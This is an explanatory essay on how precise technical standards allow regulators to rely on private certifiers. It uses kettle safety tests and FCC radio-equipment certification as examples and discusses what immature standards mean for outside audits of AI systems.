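# How technical standards allow certification by outside auditors, and what happens when the standards are immature

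## Standards, certification and accreditation

Conformity assessment is any procedure for showing that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. A technician who boils a kettle dry to see whether the board under it catches fire and an auditor who reads a factory's complaint records are both doing it. Governments do some of this work themselves, but for many products they write the legal requirement and leave the checking to private organisations or the manufacturer.

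Certification by outside auditors relies on technical standards, which are published documents that set requirements, test methods or both. This section covers why a precise standard lets a government leave certification to outsiders, what else the arrangement needs, and what happens when laws, company commitments and buyers call for outside audits of AI before the standards are mature.

*Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), reported that certification was consistently one of the last parts of a governance system to mature in other industries. CDEI staff had spoken to experts in fields from aerospace to medical devices. Electric kettles are a convenient first example because the process of checking them matured long ago.

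### The legal requirement and the technical standard

Kettles on sale in the EU fall under the Low Voltage Directive, formally *Directive 2014/35/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014). Its safety objectives fit on about a page. One of them is that equipment must not produce "temperatures, arcs or radiation which would cause a danger". A technician could not do much with that sentence alone, because it sets no temperature limit and does not specify where on the kettle to measure or after how many minutes. The European Union deliberately limited the directive to safety objectives and relied on standards for the detailed specifications.

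The detailed requirements for kettles are in a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a worldwide federation of national committees. The current edition, *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2024), also covers rice cookers, yoghurt makers and livestock feed boilers. Countries publish national versions, such as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Household and Similar Electrical Appliances* (2009), which follows the IEC's 2005 text with a few changes. Most of the Indian standard's clauses on kettles give a requirement, a test and a pass mark.

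For example, a kettle's lid must not fall off when someone pours. The tester fills the kettle to its rated capacity, closes the lid as the instructions direct, boils the water and pours out about 90 percent of it in the normal way. The kettle passes if the lid stays on and water comes only from the spout.

In the harsher boil-dry test, the tester stands the empty kettle on plywood about 20 mm thick, disables the cut-out that normally switches it off, and runs it at 0.85 or 1.15 times its rated power, whichever is worse. Any flames must stay inside the kettle's enclosure, the plywood must not ignite, and live parts must be out of reach afterwards. The tester also lifts a cordless kettle off its stand 10,000 times with current flowing and 10,000 times without. The standard also specifies how to round the measurements.

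A mature standard specifies what testers measure, how they measure it and what counts as passing, so that competent testers reach the same verdict. The kettle standard comes close but leaves some room for judgement. For example, kettles must not emit sudden jets of steam likely to endanger the user, and the tester checks this by watching. The IEC also warns that a kettle can comply with the whole text and still fall short of the standard's safety principles if an examiner finds another feature that makes it less safe. Conversely, an examiner may accept an unusual material or construction if it proves substantially equivalent.

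Standards are voluntary by default. The European Union (2024) legally defines a standard as a technical specification, adopted by a recognised standards body, "with which compliance is not compulsory". Standards become mandatory when a regulation requires them, according to the OECD's *Reinforcing Regulatory Frameworks through Standards, Measurements and Assurance*. Governments often give makers a reason to follow a standard instead of requiring it.

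### Presumption of conformity

In the EU, harmonised standards give manufacturers a legal shortcut to showing that their products comply with the law. A harmonised standard is one that the European standards organisations adopt at the European Commission's request to support a particular law. The Commission assesses the standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. From that day, Article 12 of the Low Voltage Directive creates a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must presume that equipment that meets the standard also meets the safety objectives the standard covers. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/1956* (2019) lists the European kettle standard, EN 60335-2-15:2016.

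A kettle maker may meet the objectives without following the standard, but it then has to describe its own solution in the technical file and show that the solution is good enough, which is more work and less certain. If no harmonised standard exists yet, authorities under the directive accept certain published IEC provisions and, failing those, the national standards of the country of manufacture, provided they give equivalent safety.

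The presumption of conformity covers only what the standard covers. KAN, the German commission that represents workplace safety in standards work, warns in *Presumption of conformity* that even a standard referenced in the Official Journal may not cover every necessary aspect of the law. The presumption also does not carry over to another country's law. According to the UK government's guidance, *Using harmonised standards for placing CE marked products in Great Britain* (2025), a product that follows the EU standard and relies on the EU's CE mark gets no presumption under the British regulations.

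A test method without a pass mark is not enough either. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2023/2723* (2023) set a date for removing several dozen standards from the list because they covered test methods, guidance or generic matters and could not fulfil the safety objectives. A method for testing how a cable burns, for example, cannot show that the cable is safe unless someone also specifies how much burning is too much.

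### Testing, certification and accreditation

People use the words testing, certification and accreditation loosely, but they mean different things. Testing produces a result, such as that a kettle's lid stayed on. Certification is a third party's written statement that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. The certification body, often a private company, reviews the test reports and other evidence before it issues the statement. Accreditation is a formal check that a laboratory or certification body is competent and impartial. The accreditation body does not assess the products they test or certify.

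The international vocabulary for the field, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), treats all of these, along with inspection, as kinds of conformity assessment. Its definition allows for a negative outcome, so a test that shows a kettle is unsafe also counts.

For a kettle that carries a certificate, the chain of actors usually runs as follows.

1. The regulator sets the legal requirement and decides whose certificates it will accept.
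2. The accreditation body assesses the laboratories and certification bodies.
3. The laboratory tests the kettle, and the certification body reviews the evidence and issues the certificate.
4. The maker sells the kettle and keeps later production the same as the samples that passed.

Once goods are on sale, market surveillance authorities check them. The OECD groups these activities with standards and metrology, the science of measurement, as one "quality infrastructure". Metrology matters even for kettles, for example, because the heating test for some of them ends a set number of minutes after the water reaches 95°C, and two laboratories need thermometers that give the same reading.

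The body that writes a standard need not certify products against it. The IEC does not attest that products conform to its standards, but leaves that to independent certification bodies. Many of these work through the IECEE, an IEC system in which certification bodies in different countries recognise one another's test results. The catalogue entry for an older edition of the kettle standard, IECEE's *IEC 60335-2-15:2002* (2002), has places for a test report form and a list of testing equipment. In India, the Bureau of Indian Standards both publishes the kettle standard and licenses makers to use its certification mark.

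A certificate covers a whole model, but the laboratory tests only a few units, so certification needs a sampling rule. Under the Indian standard, the tester takes a sample from regular production, preferably at random. If it fails, the testing authority may call for fresh samples, up to twice the original number, all of which must pass.

### Who does the checking, and what the certificate covers

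The UK's national standards body, BSI, sorts assessors into first, second and third parties. The first party is the maker or supplier of the thing being assessed. The second party is the buyer, or someone with a buyer's interest in it. A third party is independent of both.

A kettle sold in the EU needs only first-party assessment, or self-declaration, with no outside certificate. The maker draws up the technical file, including a risk analysis and test reports, declares "on his sole responsibility" that the kettle complies, and affixes the CE mark. It must keep the file and the declaration for the authorities for ten years. The maker may pay a laboratory to run the tests, but the declaration is still its own. For riskier products, some EU laws require an outside check by a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to carry out third-party assessment under the relevant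 law.

Buyers also set their own requirements. On GeM, the Indian government's purchasing site, the listing *domestic electric kettles-ISM* for a one-litre steel kettle has fields for the relevant Indian standard, the certification mark and a test report from a government or accredited laboratory. The seller answered "No" for the mark and "Yes" for the report, but gave no report number or laboratory name. A buyer who asks for those details is making a second-party check, even though the evidence would come from a third-party laboratory.

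Outside auditors also differ in how independent they are. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), a paper on AI audits, distinguishes outside auditors whom the developer selects or pays from those who are independent of the developer, such as public bodies and the auditors they appoint. Auditors in the first group risk losing fees if their findings displease the developer.

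A certificate's value depends on what it covers as much as on who issues it. In product certification, the certification body states that a model of kettle meets the requirements for kettles. In management-system certification, it states that the company follows certain processes for keeping records, training staff, investigating complaints and correcting mistakes. A company with a valid management-system certificate can still make a kettle with a faulty lid. The certificate is useful because it gives some reason to expect that the company will notice and fix the fault, but the certification body has not tested the kettle. Certificates for AI management systems are of this second type.

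### Three jobs in every audit

Any audit involves three jobs, which Stein and colleagues describe as developing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. For the kettle lid, an IEC committee wrote the test method, a technician boils the water and pours it, and a certification body or the maker decides whether the lid passes. Different people can do each job, so an audit need not have a single auditor.

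A government can let outside bodies set the assessment method, collect the evidence and judge it, though it normally keeps some powers. For kettles, the government handed over all three tasks. Private radio certification bodies collect and judge evidence under public oversight.

Legislators set the safety objectives, standards bodies fill in the detail, and public officials decide which standards to recognise. In July 2025, for example, the European Commission withdrew the reference to a standard for whirlpool baths and restricted the general standard for household appliances, which the kettle standard supplements (*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/1457*, 2025).

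Governments usually keep the power to grant waivers too. A waiver is permission to depart from a rule in a particular case. It releases the maker from the requirement itself, whereas an examiner who accepts an unusual material still requires the kettle to meet the purpose of the requirement. A certification body can refuse or withdraw a certificate, but fines and bans need public authority. Under the European Union's directive, member states must act against improper use of the CE mark.

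A regulator delegates when it transfers some checking or approval work to others but keeps control of the rules. Delegation to an independent body is usually called outsourcing. A regulator can also delegate to a manufacturer's own staff, as it does when employees of aircraft makers act on its behalf. When a kettle maker self-declares, its employees also judge its product, but they speak for the company. Employees with delegated authority make findings on behalf of the regulator, which can supervise them and take the authority away.

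| Arrangement | Who writes the method | Who collects the evidence | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct government checking | Regulator, or a standards body | Regulator, or the maker under its supervision | Regulator |
| Outsourcing to an independent body | Standards body or regulator | Laboratory | Certification body |
| Delegation to the maker's staff | Regulator, or a standards body | Maker | Maker's employees, acting for the regulator |
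| Self-declaration | Standards body, or the maker | Maker, or a laboratory it hires | Maker, in its own name |

Real systems combine the arrangements in these rows. A regulator may accept self-declaration for low-risk products and require a certificate for the rest, or it may delegate routine findings to a manufacturer's staff and handle novel ones itself.

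## Why a clear standard lets an outsider certify

When a regulator hands routine findings to outsiders and keeps the novel ones, it divides the work by how much judgement each finding takes. A precise technical standard reduces the judgement needed, which makes outside certification safer in four ways.

1. A precise requirement leaves the certifier little discretion, so the regulator can hand over the verdict without handing over policy.
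2. A repeatable test method lets the regulator retest certified products and catch a certifier that passes bad ones.
3. A known method lets an accreditation body say what a competent laboratory or certifier must be able to do.
4. Common criteria make certificates comparable, so certifiers can compete on speed and price.

Lesley McAllister's *Harnessing Private Regulation* (2014) examines eight programmes in which US federal agencies rely on private bodies to check compliance. It recommends standards that can be assessed objectively, with numbers where possible, because otherwise the private bodies' verdicts are more likely to be unreliable and inconsistent. Most of the programmes used measurable product standards, including those for children's products, telecommunications equipment and water-saving toilets. This pattern fits the argument but is weak evidence for it, because agencies may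 have chosen these fields for another reason, such as that private laboratories already worked in some of them.

### A numeric limit and an "appropriate" level

Computers and other digital devices give off stray radio energy, which can interfere with broadcasts. For devices sold for home use, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) limits the field strength 3 metres from the device. The limit is 100 microvolts per metre at frequencies from 30 to 88 MHz, 150 from 88 to 216 MHz, 200 from 216 to 960 MHz, and 500 above that. The rules also name a measurement procedure, in which the tester rotates the device on a turntable and moves the antenna up and down to find the strongest emission. A device that clearly gives off 140 microvolts per metre at 60 MHz fails no matter who tests it.

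The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate" level of robustness. For a system that reads X-rays, an auditor has to decide which disturbances count (blurred images, an unfamiliar scanner, deliberate tampering), how many images to test and how many extra mistakes to tolerate. One competent auditor might blur 1,000 images and accept a 2 percent rise in missed fractures. Another might insist on trials in three hospitals and accept no rise. Both auditors have followed the law, but they have made different decisions about how much risk patients should bear, and people normally expect a legislature or public agency to decide that.

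A drafter who followed ISO/IEC 17007, the international guide to writing checkable requirements, would write the robustness duty more like the radio limit. The 2009 edition advises drafters to state a result, with limiting values and tolerances where relevant, and a method for verifying it. The wording should be precise enough that everyone interprets it the same way.

The guide also advises drafters to keep a product's requirements separate from the rules on who checks it. The maker, a buyer or an independent body can then assess the product against the same text, and a regulator can switch from self-declaration to certification without rewriting the standard. ISO/IEC replaced this edition in February 2026 but kept the principles that a standard should not favor one type of checker and that results should be comparable.

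### Discretion and policy

Certifiers who interpret a vague rule make policy, even if no one intended them to. In *Supervising Outsourcing*, Mendelson notes that private bodies can make policy explicitly, by writing standards that agencies adopt, or implicitly, by verifying compliance with a regulator's objectives.

McAllister (2012), in *Regulation by Third-Party Verification*, writes that some legal requirements are bright-line rules, but many are more subjective and take substantial interpretation. She treats this as a reason for caution, citing the legal scholar Jody Freeman's view that highly discretionary work should either stay inside public agencies or come with strict public duties, such as accountability and due process. The FCC is also more cautious about novel equipment, requiring private certifiers to consult it in some cases.

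US agencies describe the role of private checkers narrowly. According to *Agency Use of Third-Party Programs to Assess Regulatory Compliance* (2012), by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, agencies generally do not delegate regulatory authority to these checkers. They authorise technical tasks and rely on the results in their own enforcement. That description fits taking a reading at 60 MHz, but when a standard requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, the technical task and the regulatory decision are hard to tell apart.

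A precise standard still involves a policy choice, but moves it to whoever writes the standard. The FCC, a public agency, set the limit for stray emissions at 100 microvolts per metre, which trades clearer reception against costlier shielding. Often, though, a private committee writes the standard. By 2013, US federal regulations had incorporated more than 9,500 private standards. McAllister reports a 1990 study of safety standards which found that industry members could outvote consumer advocates on such committees and weaken the standards.

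A government that wants to keep control of policy therefore has to watch the committee as well as the certifiers. This is still less work than supervising discretionary verdicts, because officials can review one standard instead of thousands of decisions.

### Repeatability and retesting

A test is repeatable if the same laboratory gets the same result when it tests the same item again, and reproducible if a different laboratory does too. Regulators need tests that are both. If a test is reproducible, officials can buy a certified product in a shop, test it themselves and hold the certifier accountable if the results differ.

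Without a fixed method, even honestly reported numbers are hard to compare. Under the US Toxics Release Inventory, large polluters report how much of certain chemicals they release each year, usually as estimates. McAllister notes that some reported declines may have come from changes in how factories estimated their releases, because the rules for estimating were unclear.

Energy Star, the US government's energy-efficiency label, relies heavily on retesting. As McAllister described the programme in 2012, certification bodies had to test at least 10 percent of their certified models every year. They also had to offer challenge tests, which let a company dispute a competitor's compliance. A rival manufacturer has the expertise to spot a false claim and a strong motive to do so, and a common test method gives it a way to prove the claim is false.

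A modest amount of retesting can expose a careless certifier. Suppose that 10 percent of the models a certifier has passed actually exceed the limit, and the regulator tests 20 of its models at random with a method that always gives the right answer. The chance of finding at least one bad model is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. If only 1 percent are bad, the chance falls to about 18 percent, so spot checks are much better at catching careless certifiers than rare mistakes.

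A product may fail a retest because the maker changed it after the original test, so to show that the certifier was at fault, the regulator also needs the old test report and ideally the old sample. With a clear standard, this is still a dispute about facts. If the standard instead requires "appropriate" robustness, a certifier accused of misjudging it can reply that it took a different and equally reasonable view, and the regulator would struggle to suspend it.

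A regulator's ability to act on a private inspector's findings also depends on the records that support them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let accredited private inspectors visit medical device factories. McAllister reports that if they found signs of a violation, the FDA had to inspect the factory again to collect evidence for formal enforcement.

### What an accreditation body can check

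To judge a laboratory's competence, an accreditation body needs to know what the work consists of. For the radio limit, an assessor can check that the laboratory has a suitable test site, a calibrated antenna and staff who can follow the procedure. The assessor can also send the laboratory a device with known emissions and check its reading. Nobody can prepare such a reference sample for "appropriate" robustness until someone has settled what the correct result is.

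For work that takes more judgement, accreditors look at qualifications and training. California requires large emitters of greenhouse gases to hire private firms to verify their emissions reports. Under the rules that McAllister described in 2012, a verifier needed a relevant degree or equivalent experience, plus two years of professional work, and had to take a training course and pass its exam. A firm needed at least five full-time staff, including two lead verifiers, and a million dollars of liability insurance. California could train and test verifiers because its regulation already specified how companies had to calculate their emissions.

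Professional standing is a poor substitute for knowledge of the subject being audited. McAllister recounts a researcher's observations of the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers auditing labour conditions in Asian garment factories. The auditors were financial accountants with short training in labour issues. They spent about a day in each factory, including 30 to 45 minutes on the factory floor, and overlooked serious health and safety violations. Accounting firms have also argued that they are well placed to audit environmental performance because the auditing techniques are similar, but critics worry that they lack the scientific knowledge.

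A regulator that has no verification method must develop one before it can rely on outside verifiers. According to McAllister, this is partly why the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided against private verification of its national greenhouse gas reports. The EPA would have had to write verification protocols and set up a system to accredit the verifiers, which would have delayed the reporting rule.

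*Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) recommended that the US government commission a study on designating accreditation bodies, so that certifiers would assess the use of AI standards consistently.

### Competition and auditor shopping

When all certifiers apply the same criteria in the same way, a maker can choose the fastest or cheapest one, and buyers don't need to care which. One principle in the 2009 edition of ISO/IEC 17007 is that results should be comparable when different parties assess conformity with the same requirements. A joint pilot by the FDA and Canada for inspecting medical device factories fell short of this. McAllister reports that the narrative part of the auditors' reports ranged from 3 to 20 pages, with large differences in format and detail.

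McAllister expects competition among verifiers to keep costs down, unless accreditation is so hard to get that verifiers become scarce. But she warns that companies can shop around for a favourable verifier. Clear criteria reduce this risk because they leave verifiers less room to attract customers by being lenient.

Suppose the maker of a bad product can try n auditors and keep quiet about the refusals. If each auditor wrongly passes the product with probability p, and the auditors' errors are independent, all n refuse with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The maker therefore gets at least one pass with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table gives this probability for two hypothetical error rates.

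| Auditors the maker may try | Chance of a pass if p = 0.05 | Chance of a pass if p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 30% |
| 2 | 10% | 51% |
| 5 | 23% | 83% |
| 10 | 40% | 97% |

A clear standard should make an auditor less likely to pass a bad product by mistake. If each audit has a 5 percent chance of wrongly passing a bad product, a maker who tries five times has a 23 percent chance of getting it certified, compared with 83 percent if the error rate is 30 percent. Since 23 percent is still high, a regulator should limit retries or require makers to disclose refusals even when the standard is good.

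In practice, auditors' error rates differ, which helps the maker. Suppose four of the five auditors have an error rate of 0.05 and the fifth has one of 0.9, for an average of 0.22. If all five had the average rate, the maker would have a 71 percent chance of at least one pass. With the mixed group the chance is 92 percent, and a maker who knows which auditor is lenient can go straight to that one.

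Auditors may also make the same errors. If all five use the same faulty test, they may all pass the product or all refuse it, and the maker gains nothing by trying more of them. The public is still poorly protected if they all pass a product that should have failed.

Ambiguity can raise p without anyone intending to cheat. McAllister cites a 2002 article on accountants arguing that unconscious bias thrives when people can interpret information in different ways, and that auditors have business reasons to please their clients. Experiments have since tested how much auditors' honesty depends on who pays them.

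### Readings near the limit

Even a numeric limit leaves doubtful cases, because every measurement has some error. Suppose the limit is 100 microvolts per metre and laboratories' readings scatter around the true value in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. (Real emission measurements are often less exact.) A device that emits 150 has practically no chance of reading below 100, however many laboratories the maker tries. A device that emits 105 reads below 100 about 16 percent of the time. If its maker tries five laboratories, the chance that at least one will pass it is about 58 percent.

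When a standard sets a numeric limit, an auditor is less likely to wrongly pass a product the further it is from meeting that limit. Shopping for a lenient auditor therefore mostly helps companies whose products barely fail. Under a vague requirement, a lenient auditor may be able to pass a much worse product.

Testers also need a decision rule that specifies how to allow for measurement uncertainty. The simplest rule is to pass any device with a reading of 100 or less. A stricter rule adds a safety margin, or guard band, and passes only readings of, say, 90 or less. The device that emits 105 then passes about 0.1 percent of the time instead of 16 percent. But a compliant device that emits 95 now fails about 84 percent of the time instead of 16 percent. If the standard doesn't specify a rule, each laboratory will have to choose between these errors itself.

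Emissions audits have a comparable rule called a materiality threshold. Under the EU's emissions trading scheme, as McAllister described it in 2012, verifiers counted a misstatement as material only if it was at least 2 or 5 percent, depending on the type of company. California used 5 percent.

### Precise rules that measure the wrong thing

A test is valid if its result reflects what the law is meant to protect. A test can be repeatable without being valid. For example, fifty laboratories could weigh a kettle and agree to the gram, but the weight would not show whether the kettle is safe.

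Companies can also improve their measured results without serving the goal behind the measure. The Toxics Release Inventory measures the amounts of listed chemicals. McAllister notes that a factory can improve its figures by switching to an unlisted toxic chemical, or to a smaller amount of a more poisonous one. CDEI warns that AI certification could also create perverse incentives, and expects certifiers to need qualitative information as well as metrics.

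Regulators may prefer rules that are easy to check. Early US environmental law often required factories to install a particular pollution-control technology, partly because inspectors could easily see whether it was there and working. By contrast, ISO/IEC 17007 advises drafters to specify performance instead of design, which leaves manufacturers free to find better solutions.

The objection is serious because, if the criteria are wrong, a clear standard leads every certifier to make the same mistake. A vaguer rule lets a good auditor act on a danger nobody foresaw, as the kettle standard does by allowing an examiner to look beyond the listed tests.

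Regulators can correct a bad measure by studying inspection and market-surveillance data and revising the standard, as the OECD recommends, but a new standard can take several years. Drawing on experience in cybersecurity, CDEI also found that the more detailed a certification is, the shorter its useful life may be.

McAllister considers private checking less suitable when a mistake could do great harm, because it reduces the agency's control. Congress has still required private checking for children's products and created programmes for imported food and medical devices, after concluding that the agencies were not doing enough testing or inspection themselves.

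Critics also say that detailed rules encourage box-ticking, and McAllister accepts that they can. Detailed rules make audits more consistent and less open to bias, but an auditor working through a checklist may miss what is unusual about a site.

Vague goals can also lead to box-ticking. Auditors of compliance programmes in Australia often relied on documents and interviews with senior managers instead of finding out how the programmes worked in practice. Relying on paperwork is tempting when results are hard to measure, so a clearer measure might have helped.

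California tried to get the benefits of both approaches in its emissions audits. It prescribed the steps of an audit but told verifiers to rank emission sources by size and uncertainty and concentrate on the riskiest.

### Certifying expert judgement

Private certifiers also work in fields where much of the assessment is not numeric. *Competitive Third-Party Regulation* (2014) examines kosher food and fire safety as examples of reliable private certification in areas where political opposition and a lack of resources had frustrated government regulation. Narayanan and colleagues point out that standards can be qualitative. ISO/IEC 17007 covers services and people as well as products. One of its examples is a requirement that states the knowledge and experience financial planners need to demonstrate competence.

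Certifiers therefore need criteria that competent people apply in the same way, whether or not those criteria are numerical. A profession or a religious tradition can supply them through long training and shared precedents. A regulator can check for consistency by giving several experts the same cases separately and comparing their verdicts. If the experts agree, the regulator can retest their work much as it would retest a radio. Experts who agree can still be wrong, as can laboratories.

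If the experts disagree, the regulator has to get consistency in other ways, which cost money. California let verifiers decide how many data checks an emissions report needed, but it required a second lead verifier, who had not taken part in the site visit, to review the work. The state also audited all its verification bodies in 2010 and judged that almost all did high-quality work, though it told a few to improve their preparation, objectivity or reports.

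Auditors sometimes fail even when they have professional training and published standards. Accredited auditors missed serious irregularities during the US savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, and auditing failures contributed to the collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001.

Massachusetts relies on private professionals for much of the expert judgement in cleaning up contaminated land. State law requires the responsible parties to hire a licensed professional, who classifies the hazard, chooses a remedy and certifies that the finished work meets state standards. The state had estimated that it would need 519 staff to run the programme directly, or 324 if it used private professionals. By 2005 it was using 165. The smaller staff does not show that the land is clean. McAllister also sees a problem, because the professionals who certify the work do much of the clean-up themselves.

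## Radio equipment: certification handed to private bodies

The FCC avoided the conflict of interest that Massachusetts accepted. When it began letting private bodies approve radio equipment, it barred manufacturers from acting as certifiers. It also did not let private bodies approve devices that had no agreed test method yet. For the most part, those devices passed to private certifiers only as their test methods settled, which is what one would expect if outside certification depends on a clear standard.

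Until the end of the 1990s, the maker of a walkie-talkie had to get the FCC's approval before selling it. The FCC's *Streamlining the Equipment Authorization Process* (1999), an order adopted in December 1998, created an alternative by establishing Telecommunication Certification Bodies, private organisations whose approvals have the same force as the FCC's own.

The FCC expected competition among certifiers to speed up approvals, and it wanted to move its staff from processing applications to enforcing the rules. Under a trade agreement with the European Community that came into force that month, each side was to accept approvals from the other's certifiers after a two-year transition, so the United States needed a way to recognise certifiers outside the government in any case.

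The FCC had recently let makers approve many types of equipment themselves, which it expected to halve the number of applications. The work it handed to private bodies involved the equipment that still needed approval, which was more likely to break the rules, disrupt safety communications or expose people to too much radio energy. Makers of personal computers, by contrast, could already declare compliance themselves, using a numeric emission limit and a fixed test. A clear standard therefore lets a regulator give up the checking, but it doesn't determine whether makers or private bodies should take over, which the FCC decided according to risk.

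### Who may certify

Under the 1998 order, a private certifier had to be accredited to both ISO/IEC Guide 65, the international requirements for product certifiers, and ISO/IEC Guide 25, the requirements for testing laboratories. The FCC required the laboratory accreditation even if the certifier left all testing to others, because someone who cannot run a test is poorly placed to review another laboratory's report. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, had to accredit the certifiers or recognise other bodies to do it.

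Certifiers also had to show expert knowledge of the rules for each product they covered. They had to recognise when a rule or test procedure needed interpreting, and know how to get the current interpretation from the FCC. They could not add requirements of their own.

Three companies asked the FCC to confirm that a manufacturer could become a certifier if it was impartial. The FCC answered that Guide 65 effectively ruled this out, because a certifier may not supply or design products of the type it certifies. Manufacturers could still test their own products and send the results to a certifier. The testing laboratory did not need accreditation, and the certifier only had to satisfy itself that the data were sound.

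The FCC's later guide to the programme, *TCB Program Roles and Responsibilities* (2008), shows how much an accreditor could check once test methods existed. It divided the work into nine scopes, from low-power transmitters to maritime and aviation radios, and listed the regulations and measurement procedures that a certifier's laboratory had to master for each. When the FCC required a new procedure, laboratories had two years to update their accreditation. A certifier could use a contractor to evaluate a product, but the final decision had to be made by an employee who had not done the evaluation.

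### One sample, a shared database and market checks

Certifiers normally base their approval on tests of a single unmodified sample. Makers often apply while they are still developing a product, and a testing company asked what "unmodified" meant in that case. The FCC replied that the sample must represent what the maker will sell. If the maker has to change the sample to make it pass, every unit sold must include the change.

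Certifiers also had to send each approval to a common FCC database, so that anyone could check whether a device had been approved without knowing who had approved it. The FCC had proposed collecting the whole application, but it required only the form and the certificate, and certifiers had to supply the rest within 30 days if asked. Since 2015 certifiers have had to file the complete application, and they must record dismissed applications as well as granted ones, so the FCC can see if a maker takes a rejected device to another certifier.

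Testing one sample gives no assurance about units made a year later, so certifiers also check products already on the market. The 1998 order set no quota for these checks, because some products needed more scrutiny than others. Cordless telephones and baby monitors often failed to comply, either because their makers were under pressure to build them cheaply or because the makers raised the transmitter power above the legal limit to extend the range.

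The FCC's later guidance set the minimum sample for market checks at 5 percent of approvals, and the commission made its guidelines on these checks mandatory in 2014. On request, the maker must provide a voucher for a unit from the market or let the certifier or the FCC pick one at random from the factory or warehouse. This stops makers from sending in a specially prepared unit.

Each certifier may check only the devices that it approved. The FCC (2015) explained that a certifier free to test devices approved by a competitor might use the results to cast doubt on that competitor. The Energy Star programme, by contrast, let manufacturers challenge one another's products. The FCC's rule avoids malicious complaints, but a certifier that reports a faulty device may be reporting its own mistake in approving it.

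The FCC said that the vast majority of devices in these checks complied, and that most failures it investigated had causes such as later changes in manufacturing. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes largely from certifiers checking their own approvals, and "vast majority" does not specify a failure rate. Also, if a certifier chooses its 5 percent sample at random, a noncompliant model has a 95 percent chance of not being checked.

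### The powers the FCC kept

The main limit in the 1998 order was that private certifiers could not approve "new or unique equipment for which Commission rules or requirements do not exist", or equipment for which it was unclear how the existing rules applied. The FCC kept these cases and all waiver requests for itself so that every certifier would treat similar equipment the same way.

The FCC also kept the power to enforce its rules. A certifier that finds a violation reports it to the FCC, and only the FCC can fine the company. A certifier may set aside its own approval within 30 days, for example because the application was incomplete. After that, only the FCC can revoke it. A manufacturer that disagrees with a certifier can ask the FCC to review the decision.

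The FCC designated the first certifiers in 2000. It kept accepting applications itself during the changeover, partly to ensure that someone could certify every type of equipment.

### From FCC guidance to routine approval

Suppose a company invents a charger that powers a phone by radio from across a room. The charger must meet the limits on human exposure to radio energy, but nobody has settled where to put the measuring probe or whether to test with a person standing in the beam.

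Under the 2008 rules, such a charger would have gone on an exclusion list of equipment that only the FCC, not private certifiers, could certify. The list covered equipment that had no acceptable published measurement procedure or that the FCC regarded as new technology.

An intermediate category, "permit but ask", covered devices that were not technically "mature" enough for unrestricted private approval. For these, the certifier had to ask the FCC which tests and requirements applied. It then reviewed the application against them and, before issuing the certificate, confirmed with the FCC that it had followed the guidance.

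In the last step, the FCC took the type of device off the list, and certifiers could then approve it without asking. The FCC had expected this in 1998, when it wrote that its decisions on novel equipment would often give certifiers enough guidance to handle similar devices. In some cases it would first have to write new rules. For example, once the FCC had decided where the probe goes for one charger and published the answer, certifiers could apply it to later chargers.

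This sequence supports the argument that outsourcing certification depends on a mature standard, because the same agency treated devices differently according to how settled their tests were. A public agency with its own engineers and laboratory answered the open questions once for all private certifiers, so they did not have to settle the tests themselves.

### The end of direct FCC certification

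In December 2014 the FCC decided to stop certifying equipment itself. By then private certifiers issued more than 98 percent of approvals, according to the FCC's *Amendment of Parts 0, 1, 2, and 15 of the Commission's Rules* (2014). The change, which took effect on 13 July 2015, eliminated the exclusion list and let private certifiers issue every certificate, including those for new technology.

The FCC kept its say over new technology, however, by turning "permit but ask" into a formal pre-approval guidance procedure.

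1. The FCC publishes a list of the types of device and testing that require guidance.
2. The certifier reviews the application, works out which questions it cannot answer and puts them to the FCC.
3. The certifier completes its review according to the FCC's answers and submits all the evidence, and it may recommend a decision.
4. The FCC tells the certifier to issue the certificate, asks for more information or tests, or finds that the device does not comply. It can also demand a sample and test it.

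For a device on the list, then, a private body issues the certificate but the FCC still has the last word.

Radio amateurs and broadcasters objected to the change. ARRL, the national association for amateur radio, argued that private certifiers had wrongly approved numerous devices. The FCC replied that ARRL had named only one case and had itself called its evidence anecdotal. In the FCC's experience, certifiers had generally done excellent work and cooperated with its staff. Neither side offered an error rate. The FCC was much better placed to calculate one because it monitored the certifiers' market checks. Amateurs mostly learn of a bad approval when they hear the interference.

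The National Association of Broadcasters had a narrower objection: it wanted the FCC to keep certifying the equipment on the exclusion list, which it considered especially likely to cause harmful interference. The FCC answered that the guidance procedure would let the agency keep control of the critical parts of the process. This met much of the broadcasters' concern, as long as the FCC put the right devices on the list and had enough staff to examine them.

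Two large manufacturers, Cisco and HP, worried that certifiers would charge extra for faster certification. The FCC declined to regulate fees, noting that there were 36 certifiers to choose from.

The 2014 order also required accreditation for every laboratory that tests equipment for certification, which closed a gap left in 1998. It gave the FCC milder penalties for certifiers as well. Until then, the FCC could punish them only by withdrawing recognition. If a certifier does not correct its mistakes, the FCC can now put all its applications through the guidance procedure for at least 30 days, so the certifier has to consult the FCC even about ordinary cordless phones. If the problems continue, the FCC can refer the certifier to its accreditor, narrow the range of equipment it may approve or withdraw its recognition.

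The queue for guidance could take several months, according to the FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* (2026). The FCC's laboratory processed 1,202 items from the list in 2025. The document describes the list as covering equipment whose test methods "are not yet mature". A regulator that reserves immature cases for itself therefore has to keep enough experts to handle them, even after outsourcing nearly everything else.

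### Laboratories and national security

The FCC's rules of 2025 and 2026 addressed a security concern that better test methods could not resolve. By 2025, laboratories in China were testing about 75 percent of certified devices. Many of their measurements may have been accurate, but the laboratories saw confidential details of unreleased products, and the FCC feared that hostile governments could exploit this access. Accreditors had not examined this risk because they do not consider national security.

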